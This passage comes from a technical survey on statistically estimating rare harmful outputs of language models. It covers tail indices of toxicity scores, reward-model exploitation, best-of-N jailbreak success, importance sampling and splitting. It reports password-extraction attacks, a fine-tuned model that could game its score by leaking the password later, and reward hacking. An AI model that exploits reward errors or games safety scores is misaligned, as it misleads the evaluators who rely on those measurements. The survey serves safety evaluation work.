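For the toxic prompts, curvature or a missing kind of input must have outweighed the upward bias, but we can't tell which from the underestimates alone. A consistently heavier tail would require a different curve, but no curve fitted to common inputs can reveal the risk from a kind of input that behaves differently.

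Schwarzer and Niekum also designed a case to make the forecast too low for a known reason. They gave a model a password with instructions never to reveal it, and tested it on prompts that tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 contained about three. The forecast was usually too low.

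They then fine-tuned the model to make the forecast accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords they had not trained on. On the toxic prompts, gentler fine-tuning that changed the model very little reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The tail is therefore partly a product of training, and a tail measured before fine-tuning may not describe the released model. A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. When they checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model, the original leaked the password in 388 and the fine-tuned one in none.

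### The tail index of toxicity scores

Jones and colleagues assume a tail index of zero and fit only the line. Zhou estimated the index to test whether it distinguishes models that look alike on simpler measures. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset. Detoxify, an automated classifier, gave each completion a toxicity probability.

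Zhou set the rules for comparing models before the main runs. Two models qualify only if they have nearly the same average score and nearly the same average over their worst tenth of scores. Each model also needs at least 500 scores above the threshold, a generalised Pareto fit that a formal test does not reject, and an estimate of ξ that stays nearly constant at neighbouring thresholds. A difference in ξ counts only if it exceeds 0.10 and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

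In the first fit, the tails looked extremely heavy. The table compares that fit with a later one that uses the logit of each score s, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit.

| Model | ξ for probabilities, top 5% | ξ for logits, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | −0.18 |

A tail index near 1 would mean a tail as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's, which is impossible in the limit for a score that can't exceed 1. Three of the four fits to the probabilities failed the fit test, but all four passed on the logit scale. On that scale, the confidence intervals for the index included zero for the first two models and were slightly below zero for the other two.

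Zhou attributes the high values to the upper limit of the scores, but there is also a simpler mathematical explanation. The average score s in a pilot run was about 0.003, and when s is small, its logit is almost equal to log s. If the logit has an exponential tail with scale σ, s follows a power law with ξ = σ until it approaches 1. A power law can therefore describe the middle of the range quite well, but it cannot continue past 1. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% changed the estimate of ξ on the probability scale from 1.21 to −1.01, because 14% of the scores above the higher threshold were crowded between 0.9 and 1.

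The logit estimates are less certain than the probability estimates because they use fewer scores. The top 1% of 30,000 completions is only 300 scores, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's rules require, and gives a standard error of about 0.06. Zhou chose this threshold after seeing the data, because it was the only one at which all four fits passed the test. Across a wider range of thresholds, each model's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19. The data are therefore good evidence against ξ = 1 on the logit scale, but are too imprecise to show reliably whether the index is slightly negative or slightly positive.

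The pilot run shows how easily a small sample can suggest an effect. Zhou added random noise to one model's input and compared 2,000 completions with and without it. The estimated index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and both fits passed the formal test. With 30,000 completions, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009. Each pilot estimate used only 100 scores, so the original difference was hardly larger than its standard error of about 0.26.

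To detect a true difference Δ between two indices near ξ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of scores above the threshold for each model must be at least about

15.7·(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

| Difference in ξ | Scores above the threshold | Prompts, using the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

These figures assume that ξ is close to zero. If it is close to 1, the requirement is four times as large. Using only the top 1% of scores requires five times as many prompts, or 157,000 to detect a difference of 0.10. Zhou's complete rule is stricter than the formula assumes. In simulations with 1,500 scores per model, close to the planned number, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials but a difference of 0.10 in fewer than half.

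No pair of models met all the conditions. Two models appeared to differ by 0.139 at one threshold, but not at neighbouring thresholds. At the threshold used for the final comparison, only one pair had averages similar enough for a fair test, and its indices differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals. This is weak evidence that the models' tails are alike, because the rule would often miss a difference of that size.

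Zhou's second scorer measured how improbable each completion was under another language model, a score with no upper limit. The generalised Pareto fit failed for every model at every threshold tested. The highest scores came from computer code, website boilerplate and fragments of formatting mixed into ordinary prose. Because these are separate kinds of text, one smooth tail may not describe them at any practical threshold.

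All of this evidence comes from one dataset of prompts and four fairly small models, and Zhou's procedure has not yet confirmed a real difference on language model data. The evidence doesn't show that other harms have light tails.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. A penalty based on KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may not prevent the language model from exploiting errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed.

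Suppose that the trained model gives rewards above t with probability c/t, where the starting model does so with a much smaller probability F(t). The change raises the average reward by roughly c or more, and its KL cost is about

(c/t)·log((c/t)/F(t)).

If F(t) is a power law, the logarithm grows only like log t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. With F(t) = t⁻², c = 10 and t = one million, the average reward rises by at least about 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If F(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows like t and the KL divergence stays near 10. In this case, no change to the distribution could achieve the same increase with a KL divergence below about 7.6.

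If the high rewards come from errors, the model can earn them without giving better answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has a light tail and no maximum. They regard independence as unrealistic, so light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward model safe to optimise.

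One study measured two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Pythia's rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20, which is weak evidence for a power law because a Gaussian sample can give almost the same estimate.

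Random sampling could miss an extreme reward, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out rare, very high rewards. The measurements are also of the whole reward, and the error component could in principle have a heavier tail.

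A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so it has a highest reward and can't strictly have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range and that range is large enough. This definition is also the useful one for safety tests, because a limit on losses gives little reassurance if the limit is enormous and losses follow a power law up to it.

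### Repeated attempts and the opposite tail

Some studies report that the distribution of attack success probabilities has a heavy tail near zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why success rates improve slowly when a model or attacker makes repeated attempts. For one query with success probability p, the chance that all k independent attempts fail decreases exponentially with k. But the average of this chance over a set of queries often decreases only as a power law, k^(−b).

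The power law arises because some queries have an extremely small p. After k attempts, most remaining failures come from queries with p below about 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of such queries is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this pattern is sufficient for the power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. They found the pattern in language models solving 128 mathematical problems and in attacks on several models with 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke its refusal on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate.

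Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same idea for forecasts. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of queries that resist N attempts is then proportional to N^(−α). If a share r resisted n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

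r·(n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, if 30% of queries resist 100 attempts, about 12% should resist 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. They did this with two target models, three attack methods and two automated judges. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. The simpler method tends to underestimate the risk because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one case it predicted 65%, Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89%, and the true figure was 88%.

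The ranking of attack methods can also change as the number of attempts increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A test that sampled one answer per request would have misidentified the more dangerous method when attackers keep trying.

The typical number of attempts needed, 1/p, is heavy-tailed. The share of queries that need more than k attempts is proportional to k^(−α), a power law with ξ = 1/α. Feng and colleagues often found α below 1, so the average of 1/p would be infinite under their model. This tail consists of the queries that are hardest to exploit, while the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on the other end of the distribution, where p is largest.

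Near p = 1, the density of a Beta distribution is proportional to (1 − p)^(β−1), so log S eventually becomes a straight line in ψ with slope −β, which is the form Jones and colleagues assume. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of their distributions had a maximum p well below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1. If such a ceiling were real, ψ would also have a maximum, and a straight line would eventually overestimate the risk. Schaeffer and colleagues had at most 159 queries, so they can't tell whether rarer queries would exceed the ceiling.

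### Are real tails heavy?

None of these studies found a clear power law in the severity of model outputs on a scale without artificial limits. Tail indices near zero better describe the toxicity and reward scores measured so far. This is evidence against assuming by default that language model scores have heavy tails, but it doesn't settle how the damage from the models' outputs is distributed.

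The tail index ξ changes with the scale. In the example with a = −8, ξ is 0 for the score ψ (an exponential tail), −1/8 for the probability p (a tail bounded at 1) and +1/8 for 1/(−log p) (a power-law tail). All three quantities rank the queries in the same order, so the difference in tail type comes entirely from the choice of scale.

These studies don't measure money, injuries or deaths, which are usually the units that matter for harm. A toxicity score of 0.99 expresses a classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how much damage the text would do. If damage grew exponentially with a score that has an exponential tail, damage would have a power-law tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and limiting the agent's reward to a fixed range would make the reward light-tailed but leave the possible losses unchanged.

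A Gaussian generator can also severely under-sample rare outputs when the true tail is only exponential, because a Gaussian tail falls much faster than an exponential one. Jones and colleagues fit an exponential tail to ψ. Their comparison method models the same scores as Gaussian, and its estimates of behaviour frequency were typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

Abrupt changes in behaviour may be a greater danger than a smooth heavy tail. In one test, Eshra and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B prompts built from its own embeddings. About 10% of its answers were longer than 440 tokens, and about 1% were longer than 645. A power law through these two points would put the chance of a 20,000-token answer at about 1 in 100 billion. Using staged sampling, they estimated it at 0.33%, or 1 in 300. About a third of the answers that passed 645 tokens went on to at least 20,000, which a tail fitted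 to the shorter answers would not have predicted.

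## Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Testers can make rare harmful outputs more common during a test and then correct for the change, rather than extrapolating from ordinary outputs or waiting for a rare harm to appear. Importance sampling does this by drawing from a different distribution, and multilevel splitting does it by copying the runs that come closest to a harmful output. Both can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. But if the test misses some kinds of harmful output, both can give an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

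### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test, the target model, gives the answer x to a fixed query. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of harm, p, is the sum of P(x)·h(x) over all answers. Now take a second distribution Q, called the proposal, that gives every possible harmful answer a positive probability. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

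p = sum over x of Q(x)·(P(x)/Q(x))·h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from Q. Testers can therefore draw N answers from Q, give each harmful one the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and divide the total weight by N. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal Q than under P gets a weight of 1/1000.

The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is

(1/N)·(sum over harmful x of P(x)²/Q(x) − p²).

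The ideal proposal gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight then equals p, and a single sample gives the exact result. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance to show what makes a real proposal worse than the ideal:

variance = (p²/N)·((1 − r)/r + χ²/r).

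Here r is the probability that the proposal gives a harmful answer, and χ² measures how far its mix of harmful answers differs from the target model's. The (1 − r)/r term is large when the proposal gives few harmful answers, and the χ²/r term is large when the weights are very uneven.

Suppose that p is 10⁻⁴, that half of the proposal's answers are harmful, and that these harmful answers occur in exactly the same relative proportions as the model's. With 500 samples from the proposal, the standard error is 4.5% of p. Direct counting would need five million samples for the same accuracy.

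### When the proposal misses some of the harm

Uneven weights can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the target model gives harmful answers of type A with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ and of type B with probability 8 × 10⁻⁵, so p is again 10⁻⁴. The proposal gives a type A answer half the time but a type B answer once in a million samples. Each type A answer then has a weight of 0.00004, and each type B answer a weight of 80.

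A run of 500 samples contains no type B answer 99.95% of the time. The estimate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value, and the standard error calculated from the samples is only 4.5% of the estimate. In nearly all the remaining runs, type B appears once and the estimate jumps to 0.16, which is 1,600 times too high. These rare high estimates make the estimator unbiased, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get the low figure. The true standard error is 36 times p, so this proposal is worse than direct counting, which has a standard error of 4.5 times p.

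A light-tailed proposal fails in the same way. In an earlier example, real severities followed a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and exceeded 6 with probability 0.00095. Suppose a tester estimates this probability by drawing from a Gaussian centred at 6 with standard deviation 1. The estimate has infinite variance, even though half of the samples are above 6, because the Gaussian density falls much faster than the real one and the weights grow without limit.

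A typical run of 10,000 samples has almost none above 9.7, where about a quarter of the real probability above 6 lies. Its estimate is about 0.00074, which is 22% too low, but its apparent standard error is roughly 4%. If the tester instead draws from a power law that starts at 6 and has the correct exponent, every weight lies between 0.00093 and 0.00098, and the problem disappears. The exponent doesn't have to be exactly right, because for two power laws the variance is finite if the proposal's exponent is less than twice the real one.

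The variance is finite if the language model's answers have a maximum length and the proposal gives every possible harmful answer a positive probability. It can still be very large, because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the proposal makes each of 50 tokens half as likely as the target model does, the weight is about 10¹⁵.

### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of tries

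Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to five safety-trained language models. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, and did not disguise them. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
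| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples each, but to more requests with 1,000 samples each.

The automated judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than this. If its error rate were the same for every request, it could be no more than about one in 50,000 on that model's answers. The judge's error rate limits any estimate of a rare harm, because a probability below that rate may reflect only the judge's mistakes.

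Angell and colleagues made their proposal by altering the target model so that it refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful samples but makes the importance weights more uneven. To reduce the unevenness, they mixed in some of the target model's probabilities at each token and let the target model finish the answer alone after a set number of tokens. They tuned all three settings on a tenth of the requests, then used the same proposal for every request.

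Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000 samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. For probabilities near 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for invented facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behaviour was rarest.

The counts are a weak check when harmful answers are rare. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and a count of one is compatible with any probability from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with a count of zero, so the comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer harms.

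Yet some of the reported estimates are much lower. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², and it rose to 0.0015 for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. Phrasing clearly matters a great deal, since direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer tries. But a run that missed the main type of harmful answer could also give an estimate as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

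### How much mixing helps

If the target model has a share α in the mixture at each token, the mixture gives every token at least α times its probability under the target model. The ratio for each token is then at most 1/α, and the weight of an answer with T mixed tokens is at most

α^(−T).

With α = 0.5, this limit is about a million for 20 tokens and about 10³⁰ for 100. Angell and colleagues point out that mixing keeps the KL divergence between the target model and the proposal finite, but the divergence can still be as large as T·log(1/α), which is far too weak a limit to control the variance. Letting the target model finish the answer helps more, because it keeps T small.

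Mixing whole answers limits the weights much more tightly. If the tester draws each complete answer from the target model with probability α and from the altered model otherwise, no weight can exceed 1/α, however long the answer is. With α = 0.1, the variance is at most about ten times that of direct counting.

This limits the error but does not find the missing harmful answers. In the example with types A and B, about 50 of the 500 samples would now come from the target model, and the chance that they include any type B answer is only 0.4%. A typical run would therefore still give an estimate that is a fifth of the true value.

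### A Gaussian fit against importance sampling

A tester could also fit a distribution to a model's internal numbers and use its tail to estimate the probability of a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with importance sampling, which directly tested a light-tailed approximation.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random input text. The models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token. They found the true probabilities from 4.3 billion random inputs and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct counting to find most of these tokens even once.

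They tested four methods:

- Two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. One changed the frequency of each input token separately, and the other used a random walk that could find useful combinations of tokens.
- The Gaussian method recorded the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, fitted a Gaussian to it, and calculated how often the gap would close.
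- Quadratic logit decomposition split the model's final activations (the internal numbers from which it calculates its scores) into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every observed value of one part with every observed value of the other, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both importance sampling methods did best on average, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a loss that weights underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high.

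The Gaussian estimate did badly even after Wu and Hilton calibrated every method on tokens whose true probabilities they knew. This calibration would have corrected an estimate that was always too low by the same factor, so the mean and standard deviation of the gap contained little information about which tokens were rarer. Because of the calibration, the result doesn't show how far an uncalibrated Gaussian would underestimate the true probabilities.

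Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No practical search would find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the hash as random gives the correct probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison without the calibration. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for those tokens. Its artificial samples assume that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. A wrong model of the tail can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed harm.

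### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a score measures how close a run is to the event, and a run must pass six levels of this score to get there. If a tenth of runs pass the first level, and a tenth of the runs that pass each level go on to pass the next, the probability of the event is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶.

The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. The tester saves the states of those runs, starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states with fresh randomness, and repeats this at each level. The estimate is the product of the observed fractions of runs that reach each of the six levels. For example, fractions of 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10 give 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

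If the stages were independent, 6,000 runs would give a standard error of about 23%. Direct counting would need about 18 million runs to match that. The real error is larger, because many late runs are copies of the same few early ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the method to computer networks, states that the simulator must be able to restart from a saved state and continue independently. Language models can do this because they can continue any partial answer. RARETRAP, the prompt-based method of Eshra and colleagues, multiplies conditional probabilities in the same way.

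*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. The method fits a distribution to the model's activations and moves through rising levels of the target token's score, instead of searching through inputs. Its estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition, but their errors varied more from token to token. Quadratic logit decomposition did better under a loss that heavily penalizes underestimates, because its estimates were usually too high.

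Here too, the result depends on the tail of the fitted distribution. The method uses a Student-t distribution by default, and the median loss during tuning was about five times higher with a Gaussian. Even the Student-t version gave some estimates that were far too low, and longer sampling would not have corrected them. According to the paper, the main cause was a mismatch between the fitted tail and the real one.

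### Splitting partial answers

Splitting depends on a score that measures progress toward a harmful output, but a harmful answer can look ordinary until its last sentence. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of splitting that remains unbiased even if the score is useless.

The method starts generating many answers and gives them equal weights that sum to 1. At set points, it sorts the partial answers into groups, makes the groups equal in size by copying some answers and dropping others, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look ordinary and 10 look suspicious. After regrouping, there are 500 of each, with a weight of 0.00198 for each ordinary answer and 0.00002 for each suspicious one. If 50 of the suspicious answers and none of the ordinary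 ones end up harmful, the harmful answers' weights add up to an estimated probability of 0.001.

Every continuation comes from the target model, so bad grouping can't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate very noisy. In a test on toxic children's stories, a version that grouped partial answers at random returned zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was also less efficient than direct counting, because the first few words of a story don't show much about how it will end. The best version, which grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by the score, was about twice as efficient as direct counting.

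Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), also keeps many partial answers, but it steers them with a learned prediction of how they will end. This works well only if the predictions are good, and Yang and colleagues point out that learning to make them requires examples of the rare event. Four of the researchers behind the weighted ensemble had published a multilevel version of it earlier in 2026.

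For the story in the main comparison, the reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ came from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it is uncertain by about 28%. All three methods gave average estimates compatible with this value. However, the standard deviation between runs exceeded the reference probability for every method, at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the best weighted ensemble and about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the other two.

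In a second test, on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates that were too low in two of the three categories reported in the main text. For hate and harassment, they gave 2.1% and 0.8%, compared with 3.2% from the weighted ensemble and 3.8% from direct counting. But a special method is hardly necessary for harms this common. For disinformation, where the reference was 2.6%, direct counting with the same 1,024 samples would have had about the same standard error as the weighted ensemble.

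The methods differed more clearly when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of harm after sampling. They set up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples with lower cut-offs. The table gives the estimated number of toxic stories per 100,000.

| Cut-off | Direct counting | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
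|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

The proposals concentrated on highly toxic stories and rarely produced milder ones, so their estimates at the lowest cut-off were about 60% too low. Testers who revise their definition of harm should therefore build a new proposal instead of reweighting old samples.

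### Tilting the distribution of answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, change the probabilities of whole answers with a formula. If S(x) is the score of an answer, the tilted distribution is

P_λ(x) = P(x)·e^(λS(x))/Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the average of e^(λS) under the target model. With λ = 2, each extra point of score makes an answer 7.4 times more common relative to the others.

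This formula works only if Z(λ) is finite, and for a heavy-tailed score it is infinite for every positive λ. Limiting the length of the text keeps Z(λ) finite in principle, but extreme scores can still dominate. Dorman and colleagues measured how hard a small model's children's stories were to read, and capped the score at 15 partly because a few stories with extremely high scores had made the sampler reject nearly every change.

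The sampler is a random walk through complete answers. At each step, it picks a random point in the current answer, regenerates everything after that point with the model, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the answers follow the tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues ran the sampler with several values of λ and combined the samples to recover the original distribution. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million.

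To check the error, they recalculated the results from random selections of their independent chains, discarded values of λ at which the chains disagreed, and compared the full results with those from runs half as long. In the far tail, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

If every chain misses the same type of answer, the chains will still agree and pass these checks. This is a risk because the random walk changes one answer at a time and may never reach an isolated group of harmful answers. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

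The extreme stories were also unlike ordinary difficult writing. Many repeated the same syllable dozens of times, which the readability formula treated as one very long word. The model gave this nonsense a fairly high probability.

### Failures concentrated on a few inputs

Kim and colleagues, who study models that are right 99.999% of the time, sample over inputs instead of outputs. They generated school mathematics problems by varying the numbers in templates and found that each model failed mostly on a small subset of them. Their method concentrates its samples on that subset.

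The failures outside the subset limit how far the number of samples can be reduced. Suppose a model fails on one problem in 100,000 and 90% of the failures come from 1% of the problems. Even if the tester knows which 1% and divides the samples optimally, direct counting needs only about six times as many samples, because finding the other 10% of failures still takes many. Ignoring those failures would reduce the number of samples much further but make the estimate 10% too low.

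The method also assumes that the model fails consistently on the same problems. Kim and colleagues expect it to work less well with a single answer per problem instead of a majority vote, because random failures are harder to target. They tested it only on mathematics templates, where the distribution of problems is known exactly, unlike that of real user requests.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

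*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), by Pernice and Aranguri, also uses a version of the target model that refuses less, but without importance weights. The method blends the two models' token scores in proportions set by β, where β = 0 is the version that refuses less and β = 1 is the target model. It measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of β where compliance is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to β = 1.

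A straight line is plausible because, for a single choice between two tokens, the logarithm of the odds changes exactly linearly with β. For whole answers, the straight line is only an observed pattern, and it could fail if there are several ways to comply. Suppose one type of harmful answer has probability 10^(−8β) and another has probability 10^(−3−β). The first type dominates wherever compliance is common enough to measure with 100 samples, so extrapolating the line gives a rate of about 10⁻⁸ for the target model. The true rate is 10⁻⁴.

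Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that drew no compliance in 100 samples. The task was to separate requests that drew compliance at least once in 100,000 samples from those that did not. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling.

This test measures only how well the method ranks requests, so estimates that were all a hundred times too low would score just as well. The importance sampling baseline also used the less safe model directly as the proposal, without the tuned mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used. The method looks useful for choosing which requests need more testing, but the published evidence doesn't yet support using its estimated rates in a risk calculation.

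### Checking an estimate

Many importance sampling studies report the effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), which is low when a few samples dominate. It is unaffected by outputs that were never sampled. In the example with types A and B, a typical run has 250 harmful samples with equal weights, so their effective sample size is 250, the maximum, although 80% of the harm is missing. Another standard check is whether the weights of all samples, harmful and harmless, average about 1. The missing type B answers would lower that average by only 0.00008.

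Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model as the proposal. They use the effective sample size to guide this method but warn that it can't show whether the proposal covers harmful answers that nobody has observed. Training can make coverage worse, because it favors the harmful answers that are easiest to find and can make the others even rarer.

They therefore tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. They also judged it by the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, because an average can hide rare but enormous errors. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, this error averaged a factor of about 16 with 128 samples per estimate. For the simplest events, which depend on whether particular tokens appear, the method was on average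 more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting at probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, even with training included.

That is impressive accuracy for so few samples, but the method needs a training signal that favors all the important ways the event can happen. If the signal leaves some out, the estimate will be too low, as with any other incomplete proposal. Few real harms have a known probability to check the estimate against.

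For moderately rare harms, direct sampling can still check the estimate independently. In the example with types A and B, if the low estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ were correct, 100,000 direct samples would contain about two harmful answers. The tester would find about ten, which would be very unlikely if the estimate were correct. But for a harm with a true rate of one in a billion, finding ten examples would take about ten billion samples.

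## Test inputs compared with real traffic

Every estimate in the previous section is for a particular set of queries. If those queries don't cover what users write, even a perfect estimate can be far from the rate of harmful outputs in real use. Few users write anything like the prompts that RARETRAP builds from Gaussian noise, but most evaluations use more natural inputs, often from a language model that writes questions or plays the user. Several research groups compared such inputs with real ones in 2026.

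### Machine-written questions

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions about a university faculty. Kucia and Gawlik used a Google tool to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 real questions by asking 89 students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, against 6.8 for the students' questions. The tool wrote its questions from the documents, so all of them had answers there. Of the students' questions, 49% needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to a page. A test using only the generated questions would therefore not check what the chatbot does when it can't answer.

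Students asked about the academic calendar in 7.5% of their questions, but none of the 1,851 generated questions were about it. By the rule of three, the generator's rate for this topic is below 0.16%. That bound is correct for the generator, but the students' rate was 46 times higher. Generating more questions would hardly have helped, because a random sample of 165 already covered 93% of the topics in the full generated set. The missing topic was common among students, so a thin tail can't explain the gap, which would be easy to fix once somebody noticed it.

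Machine-written test sets also contain too few very short queries. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 queries from the logs of a working search system with three machine-written sets of the same size. Single-word queries made up 8.8% of the real set and at most 0.2% of each machine-written set, including the one written to look like keywords.

Wording can change the result of a safety test considerably. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 3,152 messages from people who imagined being unsure whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Only 31% directly asked which it was. Others asked personal questions, set a task or tried to trick the system. The average distance between two messages (one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings) was 0.85 for the human messages and 0.53 for a machine-written set. When the institute put the direct questions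 to 17 text models, the question accounted for 26% of the variation in whether a model admitted to being an AI, and the model for 18%. For speech models, the figures were 37% and 10%.

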